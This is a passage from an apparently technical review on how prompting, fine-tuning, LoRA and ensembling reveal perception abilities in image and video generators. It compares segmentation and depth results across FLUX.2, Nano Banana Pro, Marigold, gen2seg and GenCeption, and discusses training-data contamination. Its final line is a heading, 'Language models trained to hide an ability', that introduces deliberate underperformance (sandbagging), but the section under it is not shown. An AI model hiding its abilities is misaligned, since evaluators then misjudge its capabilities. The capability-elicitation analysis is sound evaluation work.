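The best generators are good at finding the target, which accounts for their lead on ReasonSeg, paintings and manga. Nano Banana Pro belongs to Google's Gemini family, so some of this skill may come from training on text rather than from learning to make pictures. But combining language and image generation in one model isn't enough. Di and colleagues also tried BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Lance, three open models that both interpret and generate images, and none produced a usable mask, depth map or set of dots. They returned the photograph with something like a colour filter over it.

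Alignment matters because the scoring compares pixels at the same position. If an object is 10 pixels wide and the generator draws a mask of the right shape 5 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 5 pixels wide and the union is 15, so the IoU is 0.33. The same shift causes less error in a depth map, because depth changes slowly across most surfaces. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 produced the right kind of picture but redrew the scene, and in one counting test they invented new designs for the bottle caps.

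The same weakness appears when people use Nano Banana Pro to repair photographs. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) used prompts to test it on 14 tasks, such as removing haze and sharpening small images. The results often looked better than those of specialist software but scored worse when compared pixel by pixel with the original scene. For example, the model often painted the sky bright blue when given a hazy photograph taken under an overcast sky. An image editor can please its users without being accurate at every pixel, but it needs that accuracy to do well on a perception test.

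The effect of the output format is the easiest to measure, because a prompt can specify the format. Di and colleagues compared three prompts on 100 images from RefCOCOg. The shortest only named the object, the middle one also specified that it should be white on black, and the longest included a request for sharp edges as well. The scores are gIoU.

| Model | Object only | Format stated | Sharp edges as well |
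|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 74.8 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 24.6 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 11.6 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Seedream-5.0 | 8.0 | 40.1 | 37.5 |

GPT-Image-2's score more than doubled once the prompt stated the format, Qwen-Edit-2511's tripled and Seedream-5.0's rose fivefold, so all three could find many more of the objects than the shortest prompt revealed. (The sample was kind to GPT-Image-2. On 500 images, the middle prompt got 37.9.)

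The Nano Banana models' segmentation scores barely changed with the wording of the prompt. Di and colleagues infer that more capable models are less sensitive to prompts, but this is only a pattern across five models, on a task the Nano Banana models already do well. Nano Banana Pro's failure on surface normals suggests that a model can be robust to wording on one task and still fail at another, so stable segmentation scores would be a poor reason to trust a negative result on a different task.

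Tuning fixes the format more effectively than a longer prompt, because hundreds or thousands of examples can specify a convention that is hard to describe in words. It can also teach a generator to keep its output aligned with the input image. Better alignment falls somewhere between a format fix and a new perceptual ability, and it would raise every segmentation score even if the model learned nothing new about objects.

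### What the models had already trained on

The main objection to all the prompt-only results is that a generator may have been trained on the tested task before its release. Gabeur and colleagues kept the benchmarks' training data out of the tuning. But Nano Banana Pro's original training data may still include masks, depth maps or normal maps from other sources, and Google has not published that data.

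Qwen-Edit-2511 shows how this can mislead. It had a lower error than any proprietary generator on all four depth benchmarks in ProbeGen, and it also beat the specialists on DIODE and KITTI. Yet it was weak at segmentation and failed at counting. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes depth training that used correct answers from Depth Pro, a specialist depth model, which probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues say that their three editors, including Qwen-Edit-2511, had received no depth supervision, which appears to conflict with that report.

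The evidence for contamination is less direct than it looks. The report came out in August 2025, before this version of the editor, and its published depth scores come from a copy that the team had fine-tuned separately on depth, not from the general editor. Contamination is still likely because the scores are so close. The fine-tuned copy had an AbsRel of 5.5 on NYUv2, and the released editor got 5.6 from a prompt.

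Even a trained ability can be hard to bring out. Liu and colleagues tested the same version of the editor on NYUv2 with a similar prompt, and also fitted a scale and a shift for each image. They got an AbsRel of 17.6, three times as high. The teams used different settings and somewhat different sets of images, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. If only Liu and colleagues had tested the model, its depth perception would have looked quite ordinary.

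Nano Banana Pro itself is also uneven, producing excellent masks but mediocre depth maps. Training data could be the reason here too, since a company that sells a picture editor has good reason to train it to select objects precisely. Di and colleagues included paintings and manga partly to test this, because large collections of masks mostly cover photographs and training on them should help less with drawings. Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9 on manga, while the best specialist scored 18.0. Either it learned to find objects mainly from making and editing pictures, or its training on masks carries over to drawings far better than the specialists' training does.

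## FLUX.2: what tuning an open generator reveals and what it teaches

Gabeur and colleagues did not say how many examples they used for their "lightweight" tuning of Nano Banana Pro. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana V*, did the same kind of tuning on FLUX.2 Klein, a generator that anyone can download. They also published their data, their code and copies of the model saved during training.

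### The recipe and its cost

FLUX.2 Klein edits pictures as well as generating them, so it accepts a photograph as input. It has versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* recommends the base variants for research and fine-tuning. Jadon and colleagues used these variants, training every weight of the transformer and leaving the text encoder and autoencoder unchanged.

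Two models were trained at each size. The transfer model learned from 2.1 million pairs of inputs and target pictures, none from the test benchmarks. The benchmark-trained model learned from 3.8 million pairs, including training images from several benchmarks.

Each run had 100,000 steps of 192 examples, or 19.2 million examples, so the transfer models trained on each pair about nine times on average. Segmentation, depth and surface normals made up 72% of the examples. The rest were ordinary requests to make, edit or copy pictures, meant to preserve the generator's original skills.

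The benchmark-trained 4B model took about 73 hours on 16 GPUs, and the 9B model took 79 hours on 32:

73 × 16 = 1,168 GPU-hours

79 × 32 = 2,528 GPU-hours

The transfer models trained for the same number of steps, so they probably cost about the same. A university group can afford that, but the training used a lot of data, which matters more for judging whether the abilities were already in the model. Du and colleagues got recognisable surface normals from Stable Diffusion with 250 labelled images. Jadon and colleagues used about 13.8 million perception examples, counting repeats, which is more than the 12 million used to train the specialist model Omnidata-v2. That is enough to teach a network a great deal about vision, regardless of what it had learned before.

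### Tuning and rewriting on ReasonSeg

Jadon and colleagues tested the 4B model on ReasonSeg's original, puzzle-like phrases and on versions that the language model Gemma 4 had rewritten as plain descriptions. For example, Gemma turned "the ball that can only be hit into the hole at last" into "the black billiard ball". The scores are gIoU values.

| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Original phrase | Rewritten phrase |
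|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| Transfer model | 41.2 | 67.9 |
| Benchmark-trained model | 51.2 | 74.6 |

For the transfer model, tuning and rewriting together added 49.4 points, but there is no single way to divide the credit because each helped more when combined with the other. Tuning added 22.7 points on the original phrases and 43.8 on the rewritten ones. Rewriting added only 5.6 points to the untuned model and 26.7 to the tuned one. The model has to pick the right object and paint a usable mask over it, so a plain description helps little if the model can't paint the mask. A tester who tried rewriting alone would have concluded that it hardly matters, so it isn't safe to discard an elicitation method just because it does little by itself.

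The choice of rewriter made little difference to the transfer model, which scored 68.0 with Qwen3-VL and 69.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. SAM 3 had seemed to depend much more on its helper, but it also used Gemini to refine its masks over several rounds, which goes beyond rewriting.

Even with rewritten phrases, the tuned model scored below the 70.2 that Di and colleagues got from the untuned Nano Banana Pro with the original phrases. Jadon and colleagues conclude that the weaker perception of open generators is the main limit on their models. That is plausible, but Google may also have trained Nano Banana Pro on masks before its release.

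The untuned score of 18.5 doesn't show how well FLUX.2 Klein can find objects, because the prompt also requires it to paint the object in a named colour on black. Di and colleagues found that changing only the prompt's wording could triple a weak generator's segmentation score. The model's activations provide better evidence. *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two untuned editors, including FLUX.2 Klein. It compared the activations at the object's position with those in the background, dividing the distance between the two averages by the spread within each group. The two groups were already well separated at the first denoising step, before any edit was visible, and the separation stayed fairly stable afterwards.

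Some of that separation may only reflect differences in colour and texture. But the team also used these activations to build a segmentation method that needs no training. They tell the editor to remove the object, use its attention to the prompt to find the object's rough location, and then assign each pixel to the object or the background by comparing activations. This beat earlier training-free methods on three benchmarks, which would not have been possible unless the editors linked the phrase to the right object. So the editors had at least part of the ability to locate things before any perception tuning.

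### Outlines before colours

For semantic segmentation, the prompt lists a colour for each class, such as red for road and blue for car, and Jadon and colleagues choose new colours for every image. A model can therefore outline a bus perfectly and get no credit because it painted it the colour for trucks.

To separate the two kinds of error, they relabelled each connected region in the 9B transfer model's output with the true class that covered most of its pixels. The table shows mIoU on the Cityscapes street scenes before and after relabelling.

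| Training steps | 12,500 | 22,500 | 56,300 | 74,300 | 93,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 51.1 | 56.7 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| After relabelling | 83.6 | 84.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 85.9 |

From 12,500 steps onwards, the ordinary score rose by 17 points while the relabelled score hardly changed, so the model was mostly learning to put the right colour on regions it could already outline. It could have learned to outline them during tuning rather than in the generator's original training, because by 12,500 steps it had already been trained on 2.4 million tuning examples, of which about 340,000 were semantic segmentation.

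Relabelling also uses the correct answers, and it rewards fragmented output. If a model gave every pixel a random colour, each pixel would count as its own region and receive its true class, producing a perfect score. This is a small worry for the tuned versions, because their masks are clean. It would be a serious one for an untuned generator that returns a tinted photograph, so running the same diagnostic at step zero would be inconclusive without a control, such as simple colour clustering of the photograph.

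The training data also overlaps with the test more than "zero-shot" suggests. More than a fifth of the semantic segmentation examples came from other collections of street scenes, so the transfer model trained on roughly 600,000 street-scene examples, counting repeats. Qwen-Image-Edit, the nearest untuned comparison, scored 25.7 on Cityscapes when Liu and colleagues prompted it, and *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) reports 24.3. In both cases, the model was told which classes were in the picture. When Liu and colleagues merged the 19 classes into 7 broad categories, the score rose to 49.5. Merging classes makes the task easier, but it also leaves fewer colours to mix up.

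The other open rebuild, the Qwen-based *Open Vision Banana*, shows a similar pattern for depth. Over 100,000 training steps, the share of pixels whose predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance varied between 11% and 50%. When each image's distances were rescaled by a single factor, the share stayed between 89% and 93%. The model could recover the shape of a room long before it could reliably give its size in metres. But the size of a room is a fact about the scene, unlike a colour legend, so the model was missing some perceptual ability as well as the output format. The starting model had also been through earlier rounds of depth tuning, so this evidence has the same gap as the relabelling test.

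### A model that knew only one colour code

Jadon and colleagues draw new colours for every example because a model tuned with fixed colours made little use of the legend. In a smaller experiment, they tuned the 9B model for 6,000 steps with a fixed colour for each of the 19 street classes. It scored 53.9 mIoU on Cityscapes with those colours but 7.1 when the prompt assigned new ones, because it had learned to paint roads, for example, in one particular colour.

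A second model, tuned with random colours, scored 51.0 on new legends but only 31.5 with the standard Cityscapes colours, perhaps because several of those are similar dark blues. A third model was tuned on prompts that listed only some of the classes in each picture. It scored 66.5 when the test prompts also listed only some of the classes, and 36.0 when they listed all 19.

Tuning can therefore hide an ability as well as reveal one. Someone who tested the first model without knowing its colour code would measure 7.1 and reasonably conclude that it could hardly segment a street, but with the right colours it would have scored 53.9. This 47-point elicitation gap comes entirely from a colour convention that the tuning created. Successful tuning in one format is also weak evidence of how the model will perform in another.

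### Voting over twenty legends

The final models still paint some regions the wrong colour, and Jadon and colleagues correct many of these errors without further training. They run the model on the same photograph several times, with a different colour legend each time. They then use each output's legend to translate its colours back into classes, and assign each pixel the most common class. They call this legend ensembling. With 20 passes, the 9B transfer model's Cityscapes score rose from 65.4 to 73.9, above Vision Banana's 69.9.

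If a region gets the right class in 70% of passes and the passes are independent, a majority vote over 15 passes would be right 95% of the time. New legends help keep errors from repeating, because two colours that the model confuses belong to different classes each time. Voting is unlikely to correct an error in the outline, and the relabelled score indeed stayed almost the same, at 85.6 compared with 85.9. The gains were largest for rare classes, with trains improving by 34.4 points. Repeated errors also explain why voting had failed on Veo 3's visual analogies, where the model kept choosing the same wrong axis.

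Legend ensembling requires only more prompts, so any user could elicit the better results, whereas choosing Veo 3's best segmentation frame required the correct masks. A test with one legend per image would have scored the model 8.5 points below what it could already achieve. Disagreement among the votes also helps locate errors. In a run with 30 passes, at least 90% of the votes agreed on 93.7% of pixels, and 97.8% of those pixels were correct. The remaining 6.3% of pixels contained more than half of all the errors.

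The method needs more pictures when there are many classes. COCO-Object has 80, too many for one prompt, so each pass takes three pictures. Ninety passes raised the score from 38.7 to 53.0 but required 270 pictures per photograph. Asking a language model which of the 80 classes were present and listing only those worked far better, scoring 62.2 with a single pass. However, that score reflects the abilities of both models, since the language model does part of the recognition.

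*Open Vision Banana*, which is based on Qwen, used a similar method to improve estimates of depth in metres. Taking the median of ten depth maps made from different starting noise raised the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 34.8% to 51.6% on NYUv2. On one indoor dataset, the average relative error fell from 687 to 0.38, because a single sample occasionally placed a whole room at an absurd distance and the median discarded it. Scores were still rising at ten samples, so even the ten-sample results underestimate what the same weights could produce.

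### Which weights, and how many examples

If tuning only had to turn an existing depth map into grey pixels, training the last few layers might be enough. Jadon and colleagues tested this on the 9B model with shorter runs of 300,000 examples, training more of the network in each successive run. The last column of the table shows VQAScore, a judge model's estimate of how well pictures match their text prompts. The untuned model scores 0.812.

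| Weights trained | Depth, AbsRel | Normals, mean error | Cityscapes, mIoU | RefCOCOg, cIoU | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 blocks | 0.120 | 35.2° | 4.5 | 12.5 | 0.810 |
| Last 12 blocks | 0.090 | 22.8° | 6.4 | 25.6 | 0.804 |
| All 24 later blocks | 0.069 | 20.2° | 12.2 | 32.0 | 0.800 |
| All except embeddings | 0.068 | 19.3° | 21.6 | 41.1 | 0.796 |
| Whole transformer | 0.068 | 18.9° | 26.0 | 44.4 | 0.789 |

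Training only the last four blocks gave poor results on every perception task, so the information reaching those blocks was not in a form that a few layers could turn into answers. Depth estimation came close to its best result when all 24 later blocks were trained. Segmentation kept improving when training also included the early blocks and the embeddings, the layers that first process the photograph and the prompt. This makes sense if much of the difficulty is in reading the legend. The improvement doesn't prove that tuning taught the model new perceptual abilities, because the early layers may have to change just for the network to treat the request as a perception task.

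The speed of learning also differed by task. In another series of short runs, the model had seen about 16,000 depth examples by step 10,000. With a scale and a shift fitted to each image, 95.4% of pixels were then within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Training five times as long raised this only to 96.5%, while the RefCOCOg score rose from 11.7 to 45.8, though RefCOCOg had a smaller share of the examples. If the generator already represented depth, we would expect it to learn the task this quickly. But without a score for the untuned model, we can't tell how much those 16,000 examples contributed.

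Variety in the training data mattered surprisingly little. Jadon and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used only 10% of the perception examples, repeating each one more often. Depth error rose from 0.068 to 0.070 and normals error from 19.3 to 21.1 degrees, while the RefCOCOg score stayed at 41.1. A network trained from scratch would probably have lost more accuracy. With 30% of the examples, the RefCOCOg score fell to 30.4, but this drop must be mostly chance, since the score held steady with even fewer examples. In a separate experiment, three runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 34.7 and 44.5 on the same test, so small differences between these short runs are weak evidence.

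### Cheaper tuning with LoRA

For the 4B model, Jadon and colleagues also tried LoRA. A rank-64 adaptor has 102 million trainable parameters, compared with 3.9 billion for the full transformer. A run of 37,500 steps took about 9 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 144 GPU-hours. After the same number of steps, LoRA matched or beat full tuning on depth and surface normals, but scored 50.3 on Cityscapes, compared with 63.0 for full tuning.

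On ReasonSeg with rewritten phrases, the adaptor reached 63.3 after 25,000 steps, or about 96 GPU-hours. The untuned model had scored 24.1 and the finished transfer model 67.9, so 8% of the compute produced nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. The 96 GPU-hours figure is more useful than the full recipe's compute for judging whether outsiders could bring out an ability. It is still only an upper limit on the compute needed, since nobody was trying to find the smallest run that worked.

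More trainable weights didn't always help. Adaptors of rank 512 and 1,024 did worse than rank 64 on almost every task. In the Qwen-based rebuild, full tuning cut an already tuned model's RefCOCOg score from 49.8 to 24.1, while LoRA on the same mix of tasks kept it at 48.9. Jadon and colleagues, by contrast, got their best segmentation from full tuning. The Qwen-based run was short and used a single seed, and both results fit Du and colleagues' finding that full tuning can do worse than a small adaptor when data or training time is limited.

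Having to give answers as pictures may limit these models' performance. *From RGB Generation to Dense Field Readout* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept FLUX Klein's weights frozen, added LoRA, and replaced the picture output with a linear layer of about 33,000 parameters that converts each position's activations directly into depths or masks. Its 4B model scored 79.2 on RefCOCOg, compared with 65.6 for Jadon and colleagues' benchmark-trained 4B model. The comparison somewhat favors the readout model, which had an adaptor devoted to this one task. A readout 13 times larger did not improve results, and training the network from scratch failed, so the accuracy depends on what FLUX learned from pictures, though the from-scratch control has the same weakness as Du and colleagues' random network.

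Researchers are already applying the approach to a newer generator, FLUX 3 Klein. *Anchoring VAE Fine-Tuning to Its Latent Diffusion Prior* (2026) describes a rank-128 adaptor for it that learned surface normals from a single collection of computer-rendered rooms. The paper reports a mean error of 16.2 degrees across three sets of real photographs, before adding its own improvements. Jadon and colleagues' 9B transfer model averages an error of 18.5 degrees on the same three benchmarks, despite much broader training.

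### What tuning did to the pictures

Perception tuning made the generators somewhat worse at following text prompts. VQAScore fell from 0.791 to 0.741 for the 4B transfer model and from 0.812 to 0.782 for the 9B one. In the experiment comparing which weights to train, the score fell steadily as tuning changed more of the network.

The models kept more of their editing ability. On the main part of ImgEdit-Bench, where an AI judge rates edits, the 4B transfer model improved from 3.66 to 3.78 and the 9B one fell from 3.89 to 3.86. The 4B model's score for removing objects rose from 2.97 to 3.81, probably because practice at segmentation helped it find what to remove. But on a harder set of 50 prompts, the benchmark-trained 9B model dropped from 4.03 to 3.68.

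The ordinary editing examples in the training mix prevented a good deal of further damage. In the shorter runs, leaving out the editing and copying examples lowered the score on those harder prompts from 4.0 to 2.3. Text-to-image examples were less useful, and the run without them had the best VQAScore in its group, 0.807.

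## Generators tuned on a few object types and tested on others

The tuning data for FLUX.2 Klein were so broad that they could have taught the models much of what they could do afterwards. Other researchers have tuned generators on only a few types of object. If a generator is tuned only on outlines of furniture and cars and can then outline a giraffe, it did not learn the shape of a giraffe from the tuning.

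The tuning itself might teach a rule that works for everything, for example that an object usually ends where the colour changes sharply. The generator could then succeed on new object types, such as giraffes, with little help from its original training. Researchers can check this by giving the same narrow tuning to a well-trained network of another type, which is a better comparison than a copy of the generator with random weights.

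### Rendered rooms and real streets

Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, turned Stable Diffusion 2 into a depth estimator called Marigold. They left the autoencoder unchanged and trained only the denoising network. The network received a compressed image and a noisy depth map, and learned to remove the noise from the map. They trained it only on computer renderings, about 54,000 of 365 indoor scenes and 20,000 of four street scenes. Training took 2.5 days on one consumer graphics card.

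Marigold was never trained on real depth measurements, yet it had a lower average relative error (AbsRel) than six earlier depth estimators on four of five collections of real photographs. One of the six, DPT, had trained on 1.4 million images. Marigold's lead was very small on the KITTI street scenes (9.9% against 10.0%), and it did much worse than DPT on DIODE (30.8% against 18.2%).

Ke and colleagues also tuned the generator on each kind of scene separately. The table gives AbsRel times 100 on real photographs they set aside for such comparisons.

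| Tuning images | Real rooms (NYUv2) | Real streets (KITTI) |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered streets only | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Rendered rooms only | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| 90% rooms, 10% streets | 5.6 | 11.3 |

The generator did better on real streets when it was tuned on rendered rooms than when it was tuned on street scenes. The rooms contain no roads or traffic, so the network must have relied on something more general than the scenes in its tuning data. The top row shows that testers could underestimate a generator if they chose the wrong tuning data. With tuning only on the street scenes, which were less varied and less realistic, the indoor error was more than twice as high as the same generator could reach.

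However, Ke and colleagues did not give the same images to a network that had never learned to generate pictures, so these results can't show whether learning to generate mattered.

### Outlines of furniture, tests on animals

In *gen2seg*, Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2026) made that comparison for instance segmentation. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and a masked autoencoder (MAE), a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of photographs. The 86,000 training images came from the same two collections of rendered rooms and streets that Ke and colleagues used. The labelled objects were cars and 32 indoor classes, mostly books, chairs, lamps, tables and pillows.

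The target picture gives each object its own colour on a black background. Many colourings are equally correct, so the training objective doesn't prescribe one:

L = L_var + 300 L_sep + 300 L_mean

L_var penalises colour variation within an object. L_sep penalises pixels outside an object whose colour is close to the object's average, and L_mean penalises pairs of objects with similar averages. The model therefore has no colour legend to memorise. Memorising one was the problem with the FLUX.2 model, which had learned only one colour code.

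Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash picked the point at the centre of each true object and selected the pixels whose predicted colour was similar to the colour there. They tested on 46 COCO object types missing from the tuning data, including people, zebras, pizzas and traffic lights, and on four more unusual collections. They also gave the same points to SAM, a predecessor of SAM 3. SAM was trained on 1.1 billion masks from 11 million images. The scores are mIoU, here averaged over objects.

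| Model | COCO, large objects | COCO, medium | COCO, small | Wires and fences | Paintings | Luggage X-rays | Hands and held objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 57.0 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 16.8 | 50.2 | 44.2 | 56.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | 57.6 | 38.8 | 8.5 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 40.0 |
| MAE, huge | 50.0 | 23.2 | 3.5 | 34.9 | 40.3 | 24.1 | 31.9 |
| MAE, base | 44.6 | 17.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 | 34.3 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
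| DINO, base | 35.0 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| SimpleClick | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

After 29 hours of tuning on four GPUs, Stable Diffusion matched SAM on large objects and came close on paintings. It mostly failed on small objects, partly because it worked at about half of SAM's resolution.

The tuning data were broader than they sound. About 37% of the indoor masks belong to objects with no class name, including teddy bears. Yet the paper says in its opening figure that the model never saw masks of people, animals "or anything remotely similar". Further runs were stricter, using only ten or five named classes and ignoring the area around every other object. The table shows the scores on large COCO objects.

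| Tuning data | MAE, huge | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| All furnishings and cars | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| Ten classes | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Five classes | 42.1 | 47.6 |
| Simple shapes such as cubes and spheres | 40.0 | 47.1 |
| COCO photographs, including the tested types | 53.6 | 64.0 |

When tuned on ten classes, Stable Diffusion lost only 1.5 points, so the teddy bears can't explain much of its score. Even tuning on the tested object types raised the original score by only 6.4 points. Tuning on five classes or on simple shapes lowered the score by about ten points, so some variety in the tuning still helps.

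A simple rule about colour can't explain the results either. When Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash converted the test photographs to greyscale, Stable Diffusion's score on large objects fell only from 57.6 to 56.7.

### The autoencoder, DINO and SimpleClick

The MAE learned from the roughly 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet-1K, without captions or labels. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images collected from the web, and the largest collections of these have more than 2 billion. The MAE's score of 50.0 therefore shows that a model can learn to outline furniture and then outline people and animals without having trained on text or web-scale data. ImageNet includes many animals, so the MAE had already trained on pictures of them, but not on their outlines.

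Stable Diffusion scored higher than the MAE on every test, but we can't tell from this how much the captions or the extra data helped, because the two models also have different architectures and the MAE's images were only 224 × 224 pixels.

The base versions of DINO and the MAE are a closer comparison, because their encoders are the same size and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. DINO, which is not generative, learns to give similar activations to altered versions of a photograph. It scored lower than the MAE throughout, and it often found objects without separating them from their neighbours. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash think that training a network to ignore changes to a picture makes it lose information about where things are.

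The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because the MAE kept the decoder it was trained with, while DINO was given a new layer and a decoder borrowed from Stable Diffusion. DINO also scored 35.0 on large unseen objects and beat SAM on wires and fences. These results conflict with the paper's suggestion that this kind of generalisation is unique to generative models.

SimpleClick, an existing segmentation design, starts from the same kind of base MAE encoder and was tuned on the same data, but it scored 1.4 on large objects, where the full MAE scored 44.6. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash attribute the low score to the parts that SimpleClick has to learn from scratch, which were trained only on furniture and cars. They may be right, but marking the whole photograph as the object would probably have scored more than 1.4, so the training or the test setup may also have gone wrong. Either way,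 a tester who relied on SimpleClick would have concluded that the encoder was useless for unfamiliar objects.

The results also depended on how many layers Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash trained. Training only the MAE's final projection to pixels gave a score of 19.6 on large objects. Training one more layer raised it to 36.4, and training the eight decoder layers raised it to 53.5, slightly higher than training the whole model. Much of the information about object boundaries must therefore be available near the MAE's output. But in FLUX.2 Klein, training only the last four blocks gave poor masks, perhaps because its task also involved reading a colour legend or finding the object a phrase described.

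### GenCeption and videos of people

In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied narrow tuning to Wan2.1, an earlier version of Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.2. They trained it on perception tasks to produce a perception model called GenCeption, whereas the Veo 3 study relied on prompts alone.

Wan2.1 normally turns noise into a video over 50 steps. At each step it predicts

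v = ε − x

where ε is the noise and x is the clean video, both in compressed form. GenCeption instead receives a clean video and a prompt that names the task, and makes a single prediction. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the output, because −v = x − ε is closer to a clean video, and they found that this sped up training and improved the results. Depth maps, surface normals and masks all come out as ordinary colour video.

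The training data consisted of 7,500 rendered videos, each showing one person, made by animating 800 digital people with 200 recorded motions. After tuning on these videos alone, the 14-billion-parameter version had an average relative depth error (AbsRel) of 0.060 on KITTI's real street scenes. Depth Anything 3, a specialist depth model trained on about 200 million frames, scored 0.059.

This is better evidence of generalisation than the results on animals and robots, which Wang and colleagues present only as pictures. The examples include plausible depth maps and silhouettes of a dog, a tiger and a hippopotamus. They show that the model sometimes succeeds on animals, but not how often, and researchers tend to choose good examples.

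The training data also included more than people. Some videos had full 3D scenes as backgrounds, so the depth labels probably included walls, floors and furniture. For segmentation guided by a written phrase, Wang and colleagues used real footage from collections such as YouTube-VOS, which contains many animals, so the model had already seen animals in training for that task.

Training on several tasks together did little harm to most of them and improved foreground segmentation. The exception was locating a person's joints in three dimensions. A version trained only on this task had an average error of 71.8 millimetres, slightly better than specialist models. Wang and colleagues report that training on it alongside the other tasks severely degraded performance on it and also hurt other tasks, but they give no score for the combined model.

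Joint positions are coordinates, so GenCeption needs extra inputs and a small output network to produce them. Wang and colleagues suspect these new parts disrupt what the generator had learned, and recommend changing its architecture as little as possible. In *From RGB Generation to Dense Field Readout*, however, replacing FLUX Klein's picture output with a new linear layer gave better masks.

### "7 to 500 times less data"

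Wang and colleagues say that GenCeption performs about as well as leading depth models with 7 to 500 times less training data. For this comparison, they added three public collections of rendered scenes to the videos of people, for a total of 8,080 videos and 1.23 million frames. The table compares the models by number of training frames and average AbsRel on three benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Training frames | Frames relative to GenCeption | Average AbsRel |
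|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption, large | 14 billion | 1.23 million | 1 | 0.071 |
| GenCeption, small | 1.3 billion | 1.23 million | 1 | 0.094 |
| D4RT | 1 billion | 86 million | 70 | 0.082 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1.15 billion | 200 million | 163 | 0.096 |
| VGGT-Ω | 1 billion | 600 million | 488 | 0.067 |

The figure of 500 comes from VGGT-Ω. No ratio of these counts gives 7. That number may be a mistake for 70, although The Decoder's *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models computer vision* repeats the 7.

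The large GenCeption has a lower error than D4RT, but it also has 14 times as many parameters. The small GenCeption, which is closer to D4RT in size, has a higher error than D4RT. VGGT-Ω is the most accurate on average, and its error on ETH3D is less than half that of the large GenCeption (0.016 against 0.037).

The counts also leave out the videos Wan2.1 was originally trained on. They are incomplete for the competing models too, since D4RT started from a pretrained video model and VGGT-Ω from DINOv3. The ratios are therefore useful for estimating how much labelled data someone needs to adapt an existing model, but not how much data a network needs in total before it can judge depth.

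A fairer test tuned other pretrained networks on the same 7,500 videos. The average error (AbsRel) was 0.281 for V-JEPA, 0.154 for the larger version of VideoMAE V2, 0.122 for the small Wan2.1 and 0.093 for the large one. Wang and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the generative objective matters, beyond the amount of data or the size of the model. But the networks had learned from different videos before the tuning, and V-JEPA had less than half as many parameters as the small Wan2.1.

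VideoMAE could also belong on either side of the comparison, because it learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, much like the autoencoder that Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash count as a generative model. V-JEPA is a clearer contrast, because it predicts abstract features instead of pixels. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, favours that approach and considers generative video models a dead end. V-JEPA's poor depth score is weak evidence against his view, since King and colleagues found that V-JEPA classified actions about as well as Veo 3.

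### Labels in the original training

Generalisation from narrow tuning is less impressive if the generator had already trained on similar labels. *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) tuned Qwen-Image-Edit on about 74,000 rendered images, the same number as the first Marigold and from the same two sources. The tuned model's depth error (AbsRel times 100) was 5.4 on KITTI and 2.8 on ETH3D, compared with 5.9 and 2.9 for π³, a specialist model trained on more than 9 million images. But Qwen-Image's technical report describes training on depth maps, so the tuning may have revived a skill that the developers had already taught the model.

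Pavlovic and colleagues also applied their training method to other generators. After similar tuning, the average error over five benchmarks was 7.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but much lower for the newer FLUX.2 Klein (4.8) and Qwen-Image-Edit (4.1). It is unclear from these scores whether the newer generators learned better from pictures or benefited from earlier training on depth, which FLUX.2 Klein may also have had.

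The autoencoder in Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash's study largely avoids this problem. It was trained on ordinary photographs without masks, so its ability to outline unfamiliar objects can't come from labels in that training data. None of these experiments rules out that explanation as clearly for depth.

### Models that do not generate pictures

Some non-generative models, such as Depth Anything V2, which builds on DINOv2, generalise just as well from rendered images to real ones. In scores listed by Pavlovic and colleagues, a version trained on only 54,000 images had an AbsRel error (lower is better) of 5.4 on NYUv2, 8.6 on KITTI and 8.8 on DIODE, compared with 5.5, 9.9 and 10.0 for the first Marigold. Marigold was clearly better only on ETH3D, with 6.5 against 12.3.

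According to *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025), the full Depth Anything V2 began with a large DINOv2 model trained only on 595,000 rendered images. That model then labelled real photographs, which were used to train the final version. *Depth Anything V2* (2024) reports that a small DINOv2 model tuned only on rendered images generalised badly, so the choice of starting network matters here too.

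*DINOv3* (2025) tests this even more strictly by keeping the network frozen and training only the parts that turn its activations into depth estimates. Trained on rendered images, this system beat earlier ones on nearly every measure across five sets of real photographs. The paper also reports that SAM's main network can't generalise from rendered to real images in the same way. That network started as a masked autoencoder, although its later training on a billion masks may have changed what it could do. These results suggest that this kind of generalisation in depth estimation doesn't require learning to generate pictures, and that having once learned to fill in missing patches doesn't guarantee it.

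## Language models trained to hide an ability

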